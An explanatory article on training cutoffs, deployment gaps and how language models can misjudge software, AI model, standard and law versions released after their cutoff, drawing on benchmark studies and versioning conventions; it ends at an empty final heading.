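# How language models should reason about versions released after their training cutoff

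## What a training cutoff hides from a model

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers build it by running an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. Then they stop adjusting the weights and put the model into use. People may go on using it for a year or more, but its weights contain nothing about the software released, laws amended and AI models launched during that time.

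*Learned knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or tools. It ends around the *training cutoff*, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Many developers also publish a *reliable cutoff*, often earlier, up to which they say users can rely on the model's knowledge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes both. In late 2025, its *Models overview* defined the reliable cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but its reliable cutoff was January 2025. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the dates were July and February 2025.

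The gap between the two dates varies. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* put them five months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025 and January 2026). For two later models, the dates are the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026. Readers who find only one date should check which kind it is. A help page for ordinary users, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists one date per model under the wording "trained on data up until". That date is the training cutoff for Haiku 4.5 but the reliable cutoff for Sonnet 4.6.

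The *deployment gap* is the time between a model's training cutoff and the moment a user asks it something. The gap already exists at launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, more than four months after its training cutoff, and Opus 5 on July 24, nearly two months after its cutoff. The gap then grows for as long as people use the model. On October 6, 2026, Haiku 4.5 was still the newest Haiku available, fourteen months after its training cutoff and more than nineteen months after its reliable knowledge cutoff.

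A model needs both its training cutoff and today's date to work out how much time has passed since the cutoff, and its weights don't contain today's date. Anthropic therefore supplies both dates in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff and inserts the current date. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

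### Why coverage thins out before the cutoff

Training data underrepresents even the last few months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years. When a company releases a new version of its software, it publishes an announcement, and perhaps there is some news coverage. Tutorials, forum questions, bug reports and public code that uses the new version appear over the following months. A model developer who gathers training text a month after the release finds the announcement and little else, but finds years of such material about a version released three years earlier.

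Counts of training text fit this account. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases like "In 2008" in the training data for OLMo2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Although the data runs to December 2023, the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

Old pages also persist in new collections. For *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues searched the training data of RedPajama, another open model, for copies of Wikipedia articles and dated each copy by the monthly version it most resembled. The data included a complete Wikipedia download from 2023, yet over 80% of the copies came from earlier versions, because web crawls keep picking up outdated duplicates that the cleaning software fails to remove. They then measured perplexity, a score for how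 badly a model predicts a text, on successive monthly versions of the same articles, and found that RedPajama predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

A comparison in the same study suggests that repetition accounts for much of how closely a model matches a particular date. The Pile, a training dataset, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it matched March 2020 sharply. When the developers of Pythia, one of those models, trained it on a version without the repeats, its best match moved to an earlier date. So developers can counter the thinning by repeating recent text, but they have to do it deliberately.

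The effect also appears in models' answers. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) assembled 20,148 questions whose correct answers had changed at least four times since 2000, and graded models against the answers for each year. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. A little extra training on answers from 2022 raised the score for that year by up to 62%, so some of the newer knowledge was already in the weights. When training data covers a fact thinly, a model can learn it but seldom produce it unprompted.

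Those models are now several generations old, but a measurement from November 2026 suggests that developers have not fully fixed the problem. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 four-option questions about financial facts for each month and fitted a curve to the monthly scores. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores began to decline on facts from October 2025 and reached their low level only on facts from June 2026, the cutoff Anthropic states, so its knowledge faded over the eight months before that date. Haiku 4.5's score fell from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on facts from February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The low point matches the reliable cutoff and comes five months before the training cutoff, though when Li and colleagues resampled their questions, the estimate ranged from July 2024 to April 2025. These results cover only finance, and in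 other subjects the measured cutoff can be earlier or later than the stated one.

A model may see little text about a product released in the last month before its training cutoff. For example, according to a passage of the Opus 5 system prompt that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, suspended access on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. A model whose training text stopped on June 30 would have at most three weeks of writing about Fable 5, most of it written while access was suspended, and nothing about its return.

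### Four things an unfamiliar name can be

If a model with that same cutoff, the end of June 2026, receives the name of a version it has no clear learned knowledge of, there are four possibilities.

- The version is real, and its developer released it after the cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is an example.
- The version is real and older than the cutoff, but obscure. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of several sizes in a series of open models, came out on February 24, 2026, and few people outside the field will ever have typed its name.
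- The developer has announced the version but not released it. A close relative is the limited preview: in the spring of 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only, so plenty of people could read about a model that they had no way of calling.
- Somebody made the name up, or misremembered it. "Claude Haiku 5" sounds right beside Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but Anthropic went from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5.

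A model may be unable to tell from memory whether an unfamiliar version came out after its cutoff, is obscure, or doesn't exist. Training text that ends in June 2026 would be the same whether Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.2, Haiku 5, both or neither. Both names follow a familiar pattern, so neither looks odd. An obscure or merely announced version may appear in the data a few times, but often too rarely for the model to recall it. If a popular product had come out in 2022, a model from 2026 would very probably know its name, so not recognizing the name is evidence that no such product came out then. For anything that might date from the last months before the cutoff or later, not recognizing the name is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

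Missing knowledge does not reliably stop a model from answering. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that asks models about dated events, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined 5.9% of questions about events before its measured cutoff and 32.2% of those about later events. It still attempted about two thirds of the later questions, though it could hardly have learned the answers.

### One request, three failures

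Suppose that in early December 2026 a programmer asks a coding assistant for a short script that sends a question to Claude Fable 5.2. The assistant's training cutoff is the end of June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the model's release on November 9 under the identifier `claude-fable-5-2`. To reach the model, a program sends that identifier to Anthropic's servers along with the question and some settings. The release falls within the assistant's five-month deployment gap.

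The assistant may replace the name with an older one, such as `claude-fable-5` or the name of an even earlier Claude model that its training text covered in far more detail. This is perhaps the hardest failure to notice, because the script works. Anthropic still serves Fable 5, so the programmer gets sensible replies from the wrong model and pays more for them. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

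The assistant may also make a *false denial*, stating or assuming that a real version does not exist because it is missing from the model's training data. A programmer who read the announcement that morning will be annoyed and carry on, but one who heard the name from a colleague may conclude that the colleague was wrong. Anthropic has evidently worried about false denials of its own news. It wrote the passage that Willison quoted because Opus 5, with a cutoff of May 2026, could not have learned about the June suspension of Fable 5. In the passage, Anthropic sets out the facts and instructs the model to confirm them if a user asks. Such a notice helps only with events that someone thought to include.

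The assistant may also accept the name, write `claude-fable-5-2` correctly, and guess the details from what it has learned about Fable 5 and its relatives. Much of this will be right. Both models accept a million tokens of text at once and return up to 128,000, and both always use step-by-step "thinking" before an answer. But the price would be wrong. The assistant might also choose the wrong tool for operating a computer screen, `computer_20251124`, which produces an error on Fable 5.2 everywhere except on Amazon's service. An *anachronistic error* is giving a feature, rule or function that belongs to a different version from the one the user asked about. Some of these errors make the script fail, which alerts the user, but a wrong price in a paragraph of explanation gives no such warning.

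Guessing how a new version behaves from an older one gets riskier the further apart they are. Anthropic warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 can break on Haiku 5.5 in several places, including where it uses `temperature`, a common setting that controls how varied the output is. An assistant that had learned only about the older model would routinely include such settings in code for the newer one.

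### What is latest, what exists, what it contains

Users ask three different things about versions, and learned knowledge serves each of them differently.

The correct answer to "What is the latest version?" changes with each release. Between September 22 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, each a *successor*, meaning a later version in the same series as one the assistant knows. An assistant with a June cutoff would give an outdated answer for all four series. It can support only a claim about which version was newest in June. If it instead guessed the next version, it would produce an *extrapolated version*, an identifier that may or may not exist. Guessing "Opus 5" after Opus 4.8 would have been correct, but guessing "Haiku 5" after Haiku 4.5 would have produced an *invented version*, one that fits the naming convention but was never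 released.

If a model's training text describes a release, the model can conclude that the version exists, and later events won't change that. If the text doesn't mention a version, the model can conclude that it doesn't exist only for a period the text covers well. A version that exists may still be unavailable. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, after which a script that names that model would stop working.

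A model can't infer what a version contains just from knowing that it exists. Even accurate knowledge of a version from training can become outdated, because developers change products without renaming them. For example, Anthropic halved its price for re-reading stored input nine days after launching Sonnet 5.5.

An assistant that substitutes Fable 5 in the script is giving an outdated answer to a question the programmer never asked, which is what the latest model is. The programmer assumes that Fable 5.2 exists, and the assistant has no evidence that it doesn't. The assistant doesn't know the model's exact identifier or which settings it accepts, so it should look those up if it has *retrieval*, the ability to draw on outside text or data when it answers. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* in October 2026, the company's Models API returns the available models with their limits and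 some of their capabilities. One query would show whether the programmer can call Fable 5.2 and under what name. The change to the computer-use tool is in the release notes.

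## How versions are named, and when the pattern breaks

An assistant that can't look anything up can still reason from the version names it learned in training, which usually follow a pattern. It might infer that a successor exists, what the developer named it, or what the new version contains. One of these inferences can be wrong even when another is right. For example, a guess of "Haiku 5" correctly predicted that Haiku 4.5 would have a successor but got the name wrong.

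The reliability of a naming pattern depends on who assigns the names and whether they have committed to a rule. Some developers publish their naming rules, but others only follow a habit that a marketing department can quickly drop.

### Numbers with rules behind them

Many software libraries (packages of code that other programs use) have three-part version numbers such as 3.1.0. The best-known rules for assigning them are in Preston-Werner's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. Developers who follow these rules raise the last number (the patch version) when they only fix bugs, the middle number (the minor version) when they add functions without breaking existing programs, and the first number (the major version) when they make a change that can break those programs.

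Preston-Werner gives the example of an imaginary program, Firetruck, that needs a function first added in version 3.1.0 of a library called Ladder. Firetruck's developers can accept any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. That range includes versions nobody has written yet, so semantic versioning supports the prediction that code written for 3.1.0 should run on an unseen release such as 3.4.2. But it gives no reason to think that 3.4.2 exists. The release after 3.1.0 may be 3.1.1, 3.2.0 or 4.0.0, depending on what the developers change, and the rules set no dates. Nobody can tell from the number 3.2.0 what that version adds, only that the additions shouldn't break anything.

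The promise of compatibility has exceptions. Below 1.0.0, developers may change anything at any time, so a step from 0.4 to 0.5 can break a program as badly as a new major version. A label after a hyphen, as in 1.0.0-alpha, marks a pre-release, which ranks below 1.0.0 and may be unstable. Developers also sometimes break compatibility by accident. Preston-Werner advises anyone who does this in a minor release to publish another minor release that restores compatibility and leave the faulty one unchanged, because the rules forbid changing a version after its release.

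Many projects, including Python, use three-part version numbers without following the rules of semantic versioning. Python 3.15 made UTF-8 the default text encoding, which can cause a program to misread files it handled correctly under 3.14. Semantic versioning would have required that release to be numbered 4.0.0.

### Dates and schedules

In calendar versioning, the number is a date. Canonical releases a version of its operating system, Ubuntu, every April and October and numbers it by year and month, so anyone can predict version numbers years ahead. A delay can make the prediction wrong. When Canonical postponed the release planned for April 2006 to June, 6.04 became 6.06. Updates also keep the date of the original release. Ubuntu 22.04.2, for example, came out in 2023.

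Python's developers release versions on a yearly schedule but don't put the date in the version number. Langa (2019) proposed in *PEP 602* that a new feature version come out every October, and the developers have aimed for that since 3.9. They stop adding features in May, when they release the first beta, or test version, and they publish the schedule long before that. The schedule for 3.15 on the Python Enhancement Proposals site gave October 1, 2026 as the release date, but the developers released it on October 9. The site already lists October 5, 2027 as the date for 3.16.

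An assistant trained through June 2026 could therefore have known the name, approximate release date and most of the new features of Python 3.15 before it was released. It would have been wrong only if it gave the planned date as the actual one.

Python 3.15 was nearly called Python 3.26, however. In *PEP 2026* (2026 is the proposal's number, not a year), Hugo van Kemenade proposed numbering the 2026 version after its year so that users could see how old their version was. In an anonymous forum thread, *When's Pi-thon supposed to release?*, one user wrote that the change was "definitely gonna happen unless something big comes up". Python's elected Steering Council then rejected the proposal in a close vote. Training data from before the vote would have included documents, dates and enthusiastic comments about Python 3.26, a version that doesn't exist.

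### Skipped numbers and abandoned versions

Microsoft skipped Windows 9, following Windows 8 and its update, 8.1, with Windows 10 in 2015. Apple released iOS 18, the iPhone's operating system, in September 2024 and iOS 26 a year later, because it had started numbering all its operating systems by the coming year. A model trained until spring 2025 could have correctly expected a new iOS that September but would have been wrong to call it iOS 19, even though the technology press had used that name for months.

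Other gaps come from versions that developers started and then abandoned. The developers of the programming language PHP spent years on a version 6 with built-in Unicode support, but gave up in 2010 and released many of the finished features as part of PHP 5. In 2014 they voted to call the next major version PHP 7, partly because publishers had already sold books about PHP 6. ECMAScript, the standard that defines JavaScript, went from edition 3 (1999) to edition 5 (2009) because its committee abandoned the fourth edition in 2008 after a long dispute about how much to change.

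PHP 6 is a harder case for a language model than Windows 9. A model has probably seen design notes, tutorials and sample code for PHP 6, so the name will seem familiar. But text about a version shows that somebody planned or expected it. To conclude that it came out, a model needs evidence of the release, such as an entry in the release notes or reports from people who installed it.

### The names of AI models

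AI companies change their naming habits more often than most, and 2026 supplied examples from three of the largest.

Anthropic used to sell Claude in three sizes, with Haiku the smallest and Opus the most capable. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its next most capable model was Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Anthropic's Korean documentation page with the system prompt for Fable 5's successor, places Fable in a new tier above Opus. Anyone who correctly guessed that there would be an Opus 5 would still have been wrong to assume that it would be the most capable Claude. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as when Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to approved organizations as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

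The tiers' version numbers don't advance together either. In September 2026 the newest models were Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, so Fable 5.1 was no evidence that an Opus 5.1 existed. The format of their identifiers varied too, with only Haiku's ending in a date.

OpenAI's version numbers are even harder to predict. Its *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini in March, and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. When OpenAI removed its three GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March, it moved people's conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, so "the current GPT" had two numbers at once. The notes are also inconsistent about one model's name. An entry from November 2025 has "GPT-5-Codex-Max" in the heading and "GPT-5.1-Codex-Max" in the text below it.

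OpenAI also changes what a model does without changing its name. On May 28, 2026, it adjusted the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers and removed the model's access to canvas, a workspace for editing documents and code. Under semantic versioning, removing a function requires a new major version.

Like PHP 6, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was named but not released. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, according to a September Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A language model that encounters the name GPT-6.2 is likely to infer that 6.1 was also released, and its training data may include news stories that mention 6.1.

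Google abandoned any clear order within its Gemini 4 series, where versions are named after chemical elements. The independent tester Artificial Analysis covered Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 and Gemini 4 Neon in November, both after Gemini 4 Argon, although argon has the highest atomic number of the three. The names are in alphabetical order, but even if that pattern held, dozens of elements could come next.

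### Which edition of a standard applies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each standard a number and each edition a year. ISO 9001:2015 is the 2015 edition of its standard for quality management, the procedures an organization uses to check and improve its work. Earlier editions date from 1987, 1994, 2000 and 2008, never more than eight years apart, so someone following the pattern might have expected an ISO 9001:2022 or 2023. The next edition is ISO 9001:2026, which ISO published on September 16, 2026, according to the certification company DNV.

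The name ISO 9001:2026 was in use well before then. ISO circulates a draft for comment and a vote, then a final draft for approval, before publishing the standard. When the first draft appeared in August 2025, DNV's *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released* (2025) gave October or November 2026 as the likely publication date. The vote on the final draft began on May 14, 2026. ISO's catalog entry for the draft, *Quality management systems* (2026), still has the status "Not Published", while the American standards body ANSI sold the text in its online store as ISO/FDIS 9001:2026 (FDIS means final draft). LRQA's *ISO 9001 revision update* gave September 16 as the confirmed date only after the vote was over. An assistant with a June 2026 cutoff could thus have learned the standard's correct name and much of its content before it was published.

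Many organizations don't have to follow the new edition of ISO 9001 yet. DNV gives them three years to switch, and certificates for the 2015 edition become invalid on September 30, 2029. Until then, the correct answer to a question about what ISO 9001 requires depends on which of the two editions the organization's certificate names.

The year in the name of an ISO 9001 edition reveals little about how much has changed. The consultancy 9001Simplified describes the 2008 edition as new wording and clarifications with no new requirements, whereas the 2015 edition brought a new structure and the concept of "risk-based thinking". ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes mostly editorial improvements and clarifications, although many people expected another big revision after eleven years. The additions include a duty on leaders to promote a culture of quality and ethical behavior, and a clearer separation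 of risks from opportunities. ISO also amended the 2015 edition in 2024 to cover climate change, without changing the year in its name.

Sometimes a standard's number changes along with its year. ISO/IEC 27006:2015, a standard for the bodies that certify information security, became ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024. UKAS's *F660 Transition Requirements and Gap Analysis* (2026), from the British accreditation body, identifies ISO/IEC 27706:2025 as the replacement for the companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC TS 27006-2:2021. The obvious guess would have kept the old number and changed only the year.

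Standards, contracts and laws also cite standards, either with or without a date. A dated reference means only the edition it names, while an undated reference means the latest edition with its amendments. ISO 9001:2015 takes its definitions from ISO 9000:2015, so an organization that follows ISO 9001:2015 keeps the 2015 definitions even though ISO released a new ISO 9000 in May 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbers the revisions of SP 800-171, its requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. A standard defense contract clause required companies to follow whichever revision was in effect when the Department of Defense invited bids. In May 2024, days before NIST published Revision 3, the department overrode the clause and fixed the requirement at Revision 2. An assistant that relied only on knowing Revision 3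 was the newest would have told a defense contractor to follow the wrong revision.

### A law that changed and kept its number

The European Union numbers its laws by year and serial number. The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act keeps its 2024 number on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, so the number doesn't show whether someone means the original or the amended text.

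The Council of the EU gave the amendment its final approval on June 29, 2026, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its signature to July 8, its publication to July 24 and its entry into force to July 27. The version signed on July 8, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still has a blank where the serial number belongs. People could therefore read the final text before it had its full name, whereas the name ISO 9001:2026 was known before that standard's text was final.

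Entry into force makes a law valid, but people need to comply with a provision only from its date of application, which may be years later. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. These are its dates of application after the amendment, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What starts to apply or falls due |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
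| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; start of enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; deadline for certain older generative systems to mark their output |
| August 2, 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, in each member state |
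| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices |

Before the amendment, the Annex III rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Legal commentary had given that date for two years, and the postponement became official only nine days before it. An assistant with a June 2026 cutoff that answers from memory in December may well tell an employer that the high-risk rules for hiring software have applied since August, when they won't apply for another year. It may also miss the bans that began to apply on December 2, which weren't in the original Act.

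Even after those dates, the rules will not cover every system. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before its date of application falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterward. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. So in 2028 a company could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor launching a similar tool would have to meet them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

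When the EU replaces a law outright, the name is even less help. The amendment also updates the AI Act's reference to the old machinery law, Directive 2006/42/EC. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaced that directive, and it has a different number and is a different type of legal act.

### What a pattern supports

On June 30, 2026, the training cutoff of the assistant in the earlier example, four successors were on their way. A well-informed person could have known very different things about each:

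| Successor | Existence | Name | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Python | Scheduled for October 1 | Python 3.15 | New features fixed since May |
| Next ISO 9001 | Final draft under vote | ISO 9001:2026 | Available in the final draft |
| AI Act amendment | Approved the day before | No serial number yet | Available in the approved text |
| Next Claude Opus | Likely, judging by past releases | Opus 5, as a guess | Unknown |

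In the first three rows, knowledge of the contents comes from documents that the developers or legislators had published, not from the pattern of names. The last row shows what a model can infer from the pattern alone. It can often infer that a successor exists or soon will, with more confidence the more regularly earlier versions appeared. It can infer the successor's name less often, because a single decision can change it. It can seldom infer anything about the contents, apart from the limited promise of compatibility in semantic versioning.

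Published plans also go out of date. "Python 3.15 is due in October" was a correct answer in June 2026, but it was misleading by December. A model that had learned the schedule perfectly would still give that answer unless it took into account that October had passed.

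## How a model judges what year it is

A model can conclude that Python 3.15 is probably out only if it estimates that the current date is after October 2026. If nobody supplies the date, the model has to infer it from its training data, and data that ends in June 2026 suggests that the date is still about June 2026. Even when a developer supplies the correct date, the model may use it in some of its output and ignore it in the rest, because language models learn more than one sense of the current date.

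### Two tests of the current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested for two such senses. One test uses sentence fragments like "In 1960 there", for which a model gives most of the next-word probability to "was" or "were". If the year is well in the future, the model favors "is", "are" or "will". The researchers varied the year to find the model's *tense-based year*, the first year for which the present and future verbs together were more probable than the past ones.

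The other test consists of ten direct questions about the current year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The average of the model's answers is its *stated year*. Base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, completed fragments such as "Today, the year is" instead.

Across 13 base models, the tense-based year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The older method of Cheng and colleagues, which finds the monthly version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the tense-based year was 2022, while the Wikipedia method gave May 2019. The comparison is a little unfair because the Wikipedia method estimates how recent a model's knowledge of one source is, and that knowledge can be years older than the end of the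 training data.

Asking for facts worked much worse than either. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two sizes of OLMo2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time. They gave an outdated answer 81% of the time and made one up the other 15%. After instruction training, the models declined to answer more than half of the questions. Years appear alongside verbs constantly in training data, but any particular host city appears far less often. Asking for the latest version of something is the same type of question as asking which city hosted the most recent Olympics.

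### Where each sense comes from

Ai2 trained OLMo2 in stages and published the data for each, so van Adrichem and colleagues could trace when the two senses appeared. After the first stage of training, on a large general web collection, the tense-based year was 2021 for the one-billion-weight model and 2022 for the seven-billion-weight model. After the second stage, on a smaller and more carefully selected collection, it was 2023 and 2024, respectively. The year estimated by counting which tense follows "In [year] there" in the same data moved from 2020 to 2024. The models seem to have learned a statistical regularity of written English, and later training hardly changed it.

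The models gave a consistent year only after they were trained to follow instructions. Before that training, the smaller model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterward, it consistently answered 2023, the most frequent year in the instruction data. The researchers then retrained the model on altered copies of the data to test whether the years in it mattered. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added 200 to the years, it answered 2223. Instruction training apparently teaches a model to give one consistent answer, and the years in the examples largely determine that answer.

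The researchers also intervened inside the seven-billion-weight model. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, and the researchers searched these numbers for a single component that controls tense. They then ran the model on one year while replacing that component with its value from a run on another year. In layers 4 through 22, at the last token of the year, they found a component whose replacement made the model choose the verb that suited the substituted year. Replacing a random component gave the right tense in only 14% of pairs, about the share in which both years called for the same tense.

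To test how the model states the year, the researchers switched off parts of it, five layers and one token at a time, and measured how much the predicted year changed. They found no clear pattern. The parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those that mattered for "Date today:", and the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. The same kind of test on the verb-tense fragments consistently showed that the year and the final word mattered. Stating the year and choosing a verb tense therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms, so correcting one may not correct the other.

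### Attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways to move both years in the smaller OLMo2 model to a chosen target. They put the target year in the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on instruction data with shifted years, and directly edited a small part of the weights. They tested the prompts on every year from 1900 to 2250, and the other two methods on eight of those years.

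| Method | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, no special training | Exact for 50.7% of targets | Exact for 1.4% |
| Year in the system prompt, after training with such prompts | Exact for 94.6% | Exact for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all eight | Exact for one of eight |
| Weight editing aimed at the stated year | Exact for all eight | Exact for none |
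| Weight editing aimed at verb tense | Exact for none | Within six years for all eight |

The system prompt is the easiest method to apply, and developers already use it. It worked well on the stated year once the model had seen such prompts in training, but the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year was in the prompt. Fine-tuning moved the tense-based year further, to within three years of the targets 2017, 2029 and 2041, but left it at 2022 when the target was 2223. Weight editing could move either year, but each edit barely changed the other.

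To see whether larger and newer models do better, the researchers repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, adopted the stated year every time and the tense-based year for 53.3% of targets. The nine-billion version also scored 100% on the stated year but only 1.1% on tense. Gemma 3's 27-billion version adopted the stated year for 29.6% of targets and the tense-based year for 25.6%. Larger models weren't reliably better, and no model that almost always adopted the stated year did nearly as well on tense.

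These results make it unlikely that the split is a quirk of one small model. They are weaker evidence about the large commercial assistants that most people use, because nobody tested those and the fine-tuning and editing results come from a single model with one billion weights. The scoring is also harsh for this purpose. It requires an exact match on targets that are mostly decades or centuries away, whereas an assistant has to move its sense of the present forward by only a year or two. When the prompted OLMo2 model was given the target 2029, its tense-based year was 2029, but with the target 2041 it was 2024 again. Small forward shifts may be easier than the 1.7% suggests.

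Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the choice of verb but not the resulting advice, so it is also unclear how much the tense-based year affects useful answers. An assistant that knows it is December 2026 might still write that Python 3.15 "will add" a feature, because its training text used the future tense. That would be a small error in an explanation, but a worse one if the assistant then recommended waiting for the release.

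### Measuring where knowledge ends

Besides today's date, a model needs to know its training cutoff, and the dates developers state are not always reliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that some of these dates may cover only the main training data. Developers collect examples of users' preferences later, and these can contain slightly newer information. The only strict limit on what a model learned in training is its release date, and a developer can still add later facts through the system prompt.

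Researchers have therefore tried to find the cutoff by testing the models. Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia. A model can have different effective cutoffs for other sources. For the *New York Times*, whose articles don't change much after publication, they used 500 new articles from each month up to July 2020. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset whose web pages end in early 2020, predicted articles from then on less well.

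The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which companies often don't reveal. Checking the result also requires the training data. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone, one of the researchers, says they analyzed some closed models the same way but couldn't verify the findings.

*LLMLagBench* needs only a model's answers to 1,713 questions about news stories published between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven for each week. An AI model drafted about 8,400 questions from the stories, and people selected the final set by hand. They kept questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death, and rejected predictable ones, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The same AI model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

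Many models show two drops, which the creators interpret as possible traces of separate training stages. That may be true of some, but models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all show a drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. Perhaps the questions get harder at that point, or the companies drew on similar web data. The last drop is probably the better estimate of where a model's knowledge ends.

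Refusals are another problem because they may make this kind of test set the cutoff too early. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date will score badly on them even if it could answer them correctly. Grok-4, from xAI, declined 6.5% of questions before its drops and 77% after them.

### What models report about themselves

The creators of *LLMLagBench* also asked each model for its cutoff. These are some of the results:

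| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 |
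| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The full comparison includes 23 models whose developers gave a date. When asked, six of the models gave the same month, 17 gave an earlier date, and none gave a later one. At least nine gave a date that was more than a year too early.

The direction of the error makes sense because developers usually announce a model's cutoff after training it, so the date won't be in the training text unless they add it deliberately. The text does contain many statements about older chatbots. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. People have posted that date online many times, and a newer model may well have learned it from those posts.

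A model can give the same training cutoff as its developer and still misjudge what it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar topics. Llama 3.3 70B gave its cutoff as December 2023, matching Meta's date, but its accuracy was close to guessing on facts from after the middle of 2021. It still claimed to know many of the facts from then until early 2023. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, its last drop in accuracy came in September 2023, so where a model's knowledge appears to end also depends on the subject.

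GPT-5 made the opposite error. Its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, almost exactly the date given by OpenAI and by the model itself, but it often denied knowing facts from before then. Across all the facts it denied knowing, it picked the right answer from a list 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Most of these facts were exact numbers, which a model may recognize in a list without being able to produce them. Still, a model's "I don't know" doesn't prove that the information is missing from its weights.

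### A wrong cutoff in the prompt

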